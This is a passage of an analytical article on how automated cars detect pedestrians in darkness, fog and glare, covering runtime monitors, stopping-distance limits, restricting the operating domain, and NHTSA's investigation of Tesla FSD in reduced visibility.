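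Better mileage data would not solve the problem of small numbers. Suppose four of the 93 expected crashes would have happened on unlit roads, and one of Waymo's seven did (the four and the one are invented). Cars no safer than the average human driver on those roads would have one crash or none there about 9% of the time by luck. Waymo's total would still be excellent, but it would not prove that its cars are better than people on unlit roads.

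A fleet total also reflects the whole vehicle, not only the detector. Waymo's cars may hit fewer pedestrians because they detect them better, because they obey the speed limit, or because they have no drunk drivers. A carmaker that put the same detector into a faster car with fewer sensors could not expect the same record.

The totals compare automated cars with human drivers, not a more accurate detector with a less accurate one. An early analysis of 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. Waymo's latest figure is 82%, although its software has presumably improved a great deal in between. The totals are consistent with several explanations for the small change: the cars may now drive in harder places, most of the remaining crashes may be ones that better perception cannot prevent, or the change in methods between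 the two analyses may hide an improvement.

An operator could answer much of this question with data it already has. For every pedestrian who came close to the car's path, its logs should include how far away the person was when the system first detected them and when the car began to respond. If the operator published these distances separately for lit and unlit streets and for each software version, readers could see whether a better detector gives the car more time in the dark, and they could spot a problem before anyone was hurt.

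## Recognising a difficult condition while driving

A carmaker whose detector misses too many people in fog can also design the car to recognise fog and respond by slowing down, handing over to the driver, stopping, or not starting the trip. This makes the car rely less on the detector without improving the detector itself.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

If the detector reliably finds pedestrians only up to a certain distance, the formula for stopping distance also gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop for them:

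highest speed = √((braking × delay)² + 2 × braking × detection distance) − braking × delay

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle can stop within a detection distance of 50 metres from about 83 km/h, within 30 metres from 62 km/h and within 20 metres from 49 km/h.

The car also needs time to slow down. Suppose that fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres while the car is travelling at 100 km/h (invented figures). If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about 5 seconds and 118 metres to slow to 62 km/h. Until it reaches that speed, it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian detected 30 metres ahead.

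Handing control to the driver also takes time. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car covers 83 metres at 100 km/h. A warning triggered by a pedestrian 30 metres away would come too late, so the fog itself has to trigger it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stationary car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At ten images per second, a monitor that reacted only when the tracker dropped the car would have half a second to prevent the crash.

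A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself, usually a standstill, through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping in a foggy traffic lane protects pedestrians ahead but risks a collision from behind. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault. The car may also be unable to carry out the manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a car that has left its ODD without detecting it has no guaranteed way of reaching a safe state if something then fails. For example, a car that cannot detect the edge of the road in fog cannot reliably pull over.

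### Ways to recognise the condition

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor: those that check the operating conditions, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs that the model is failing. Its test case is runway detection from an aircraft, but the distinction also matters for pedestrian detection. A detector may miss people on an unlit road even when the road is within the ODD and thousands of training images show similar roads, and only the third kind of monitor could then raise an alarm.

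| Means | What it can reveal | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Light and rain sensors, clock, map | Darkness, rain, a low sun ahead | A dirty lens, or misses in permitted conditions |
| Image-quality checks | Low contrast, overexposure, a blocked lens | A dark figure in an otherwise clear image |
| Comparison with training images | Unfamiliar scenes | Misses in familiar scenes |
| Detector uncertainty | Doubtful boxes | People without a box |
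| Disagreement between sensors | An error in at least one sensor | People whom every sensor misses |

A car can use a clock and its satellite position to calculate when the sun sets and whether it is low in the direction of travel, even if the camera is blinded. But this calculation gives no information about the camera itself. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article from Electrek, an outlet critical of the company, describes condensation inside Tesla's camera housings that the system sometimes fails to detect. An image-quality check could detect this because it examines the picture the detector receives. For the same reason, an impairment that hides a pedestrian may also make the check give a wrong result.

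Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images but could not isolate fog. They also found that setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather hardly changed the combined penalty for misses and false alarms (0.98 to 1.03 times the penalty with a single threshold). For their detector, recognising the weather would therefore be useful mainly if the car also changed how it drove.

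A more basic limitation of detector uncertainty is that the detector assigns confidence only to the boxes it outputs, so a missed pedestrian has no confidence value. The rejection thresholds that Patel and Jung tested can remove doubtful boxes, but they cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. *TRIM* (2026) calls such misses silent because the planner receives no sign that anything is wrong.

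Comparing two sensors can reveal a silent miss, for instance when a radar registers an object that the camera misses. The car then has to work out which sensor is right. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists timing and alignment errors that can duplicate an object or prevent the system from combining the sensors' measurements. A disagreement may therefore come from a synchronisation fault rather than the weather.

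### How well monitors predict misses

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that predicts whether a detector has missed somebody. It compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. The researchers trained the monitor on images labelled by whether the detector had found everyone. They set the limit on this difference so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone.

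On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people across all images and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the corresponding figures were 66.1% and 71.4%. The monitor therefore cut the miss rate by 57% on ordinary photographs but by only 16% in bad weather, where a car would need the monitor most. The paper concludes that the detector also reaches 85% on unfamiliar kinds of image, but its own results contradict this.

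Three methods that look for unfamiliar images did little better than chance on the ordinary photographs, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. This is good evidence that detecting unfamiliar images is a poor substitute for predicting misses, although the photographs did not come from cars. The monitor set aside images with many misses but did not help the detector find more people, and a car would still have to respond whenever an image was set aside.

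Running DINO alongside the detector also takes considerable computing time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few images, which would delay the warning.

### The cost of false warnings

At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of good images raises about one false alarm every two seconds, so it has to combine several images before the car reacts. Combining images can also make the monitor more accurate. *TRIM* found that a monitor that followed a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames predicted failures better than a matched monitor that used one frame. But waiting for more frames leaves the car less time to slow down.

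Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false warnings if the condition is rare. Suppose fog is present in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor recognises it in 90 of them but gives a false warning in 2% of clear minutes. It then gives 90 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so 69% are false. A driver who learns this may stop reacting to the warnings.

False alarms matter less if the car only slows slightly. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected slowing by 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA found little demonstrated hazard, partly because the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. There had been 300 reports of such incidents when the investigation opened, compared with 19 in 2025. The case suggests that carmakers can accept some needless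 slowing, though not needless emergency braking.

### Restricting the ODD

A carmaker can make a driving function unavailable in the difficult condition. This restriction works only as well as the car can recognise the condition. Night is the easiest to recognise, because the car can calculate when it will be dark before the trip starts, and a map can show which roads have street lights. Fog is harder, because a bank of it may appear on a clear morning without being forecast.

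A car that slows down when its detector counts many people may fail to slow down for a crowd, because the detector misses people in crowds and the count is too low. The timetable of a nearby stadium or school would be a less precise sign of a crowd, but it would not depend on the detector.

A car driving under trees at dusk may cross a brightness limit every few seconds. The *Teleoperation* paper warns that such a car could repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD without detecting it. Engineers can keep the function from switching on and off rapidly by setting two limits, for example disabling it below 10 lux and enabling it again only above 20 lux. The function then stays off slightly longer than necessary.

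Regulators and standards bodies are also starting to expect run-time monitoring. According to *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring camera-based detectors, both ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU's AI Act call for it in safety-critical AI systems.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, shows what can happen when a car fails to recognise that its cameras are impaired.

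NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) reports that one crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA said the problem was that the system's controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

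On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Reuters, the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death, and NHTSA planned to examine six more. The agency now described the problem more narrowly, as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021.

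NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed PE24031, reports that warnings came late or not at all in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed. It also mentions similar crashes identified from Tesla's responses, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A pedestrian is much smaller than a vehicle, so FSD would probably have done no better with a person in the same place.

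The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have prevented the crash only if the driver had reacted in time. In the summary opening EA26002, NHTSA said its concerns covered both the original and the updated software, and that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

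Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis, but a driver may not realise that an impaired camera contributed to a crash.

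Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts nearly every crash narrative in its reports to NHTSA and withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Tesla calls this confidential business information, but GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

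### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. These figures are needed to judge whether FSD can recognise poor visibility in time, and NHTSA could use them to calculate how fast a car can safely drive in each condition. However, NHTSA did not ask for separate figures for pedestrians, and the maximum distance may be much longer than the distance at which FSD detects people reliably.

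NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise a condition, warn the driver and disengage. It requested counts of missed and false warnings for two versions of the degradation software, and any trade-offs from updates meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. If Tesla made the system less sensitive to prevent false alarms, these figures could show whether that made it miss more real hazards.

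In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This makes the warning easier to overlook, especially for a driver who is already inattentive. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have wanted to annoy drivers less often.

The request leaves out darkness almost entirely. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. This is reasonable where headlights illuminate the road far enough ahead, but less convincing for a person in dark clothes beyond the low beams. The Honda in Kidd and Spivey's trials did not slow down for such a person. NHTSA cited poor performance in low light when it proposed delaying FMVSS 127 in November 2026.

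Tesla had until 12 August to reply, unless NHTSA granted an extension. As of 5 December 2026, neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have published the answers, and no recall or closure of EA26002 has been reported. NHTSA still refers to an alleged defect and has not determined that one exists. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes 18 months, which would mean a decision around September 2027.

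### Tesla's position and the dispute over radar

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if necessary. It also maintains that software can overcome much of the cameras' weakness, and said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation caused by glare. If this means the network uses the camera's raw measurements, the method could preserve contrast that ordinary image processing loses. It could not restore detail in saturated pixels or recover light that fog has scattered on its way from a pedestrian.

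*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that FSD version 15 changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. Slowing down is the right kind of response, but the article gives no measurements and is weak evidence that the change works.

Critics want Tesla to bring radar back. Electrek reports that the company removed it against the advice of its own engineers. NHTSA has requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests an argument for radar, but the document's content is not public.

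Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in remarks quoted by Jalopnik that radar should be removed because cameras had become so good that it added more noise than information, and because humans also drive with eyes and a brain. The first reason has some merit, since a car that combines conflicting measurements badly can brake for objects that are not there or ignore real ones. In the IIHS track tests, adding radar to a camera also did not guarantee good results in the dark.

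Radar can be useful even if it never influences ordinary braking. If it repeatedly detects vehicles that the cameras miss, that is evidence that the cameras are impaired, and the car can slow down. Musk's objection that radar measurements are noisy is weaker here, because the car can wait for several disagreements before it reacts. Radar would be less helpful for confirming that the cameras can detect pedestrians, because pedestrians return weak echoes.

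The comparison with human eyes also omits that a careful driver notices when fog reduces visibility and slows down. A camera-only car could do the same, but it would need software that recognises reduced visibility, which is the software NHTSA is investigating.

### What a manufacturer owes once it knows

A driver can see fog or glare, but not how well the cameras work in it. One system might detect a pedestrian at 60 metres and another at 20, while the view through the windscreen is the same. The manufacturer can measure this distance in advance, but the driver has no safe way to find it out. Tesla could make a serious argument that drivers supervising its system need no warning of fog or glare they can already see, but that argument does not account for how far away the system can detect a pedestrian.

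A manufacturer that knows a condition impairs its detector should at least measure the effect and tell drivers about it. Tesla's public statements have sometimes suggested that its system has no such limits. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this and 14 other public statements are accurate, and notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene.

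Warning drivers is not enough if the manufacturer can foresee that some will not be watching. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the front cameras and also prevent the monitoring, because drivers may wear sunglasses against the glare. A manufacturer that knows this should make the car slow down automatically or restrict the function when the sun is low ahead.

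This duty would be even greater in a car without a driver, such as Tesla's Cybercab, because a warning cannot make a passenger take over. The Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Restrictions can also do harm, because switching FSD off in fog leaves the driving to a person who also sees poorly and might be more likely to hit a pedestrian. Nobody can tell which is safer without crash rates for both in the same fog. This is a reason to compare them before imposing a ban, but it does not excuse a manufacturer that keeps FSD available in fog without measuring its performance.

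A manufacturer can learn that a difficult condition matters before it causes a crash. Tesla built a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in 2021, so it evidently expected its cameras to be impaired at times. It could have tested whether the system's warnings came early enough by driving towards a mannequin in artificial fog on a closed track.
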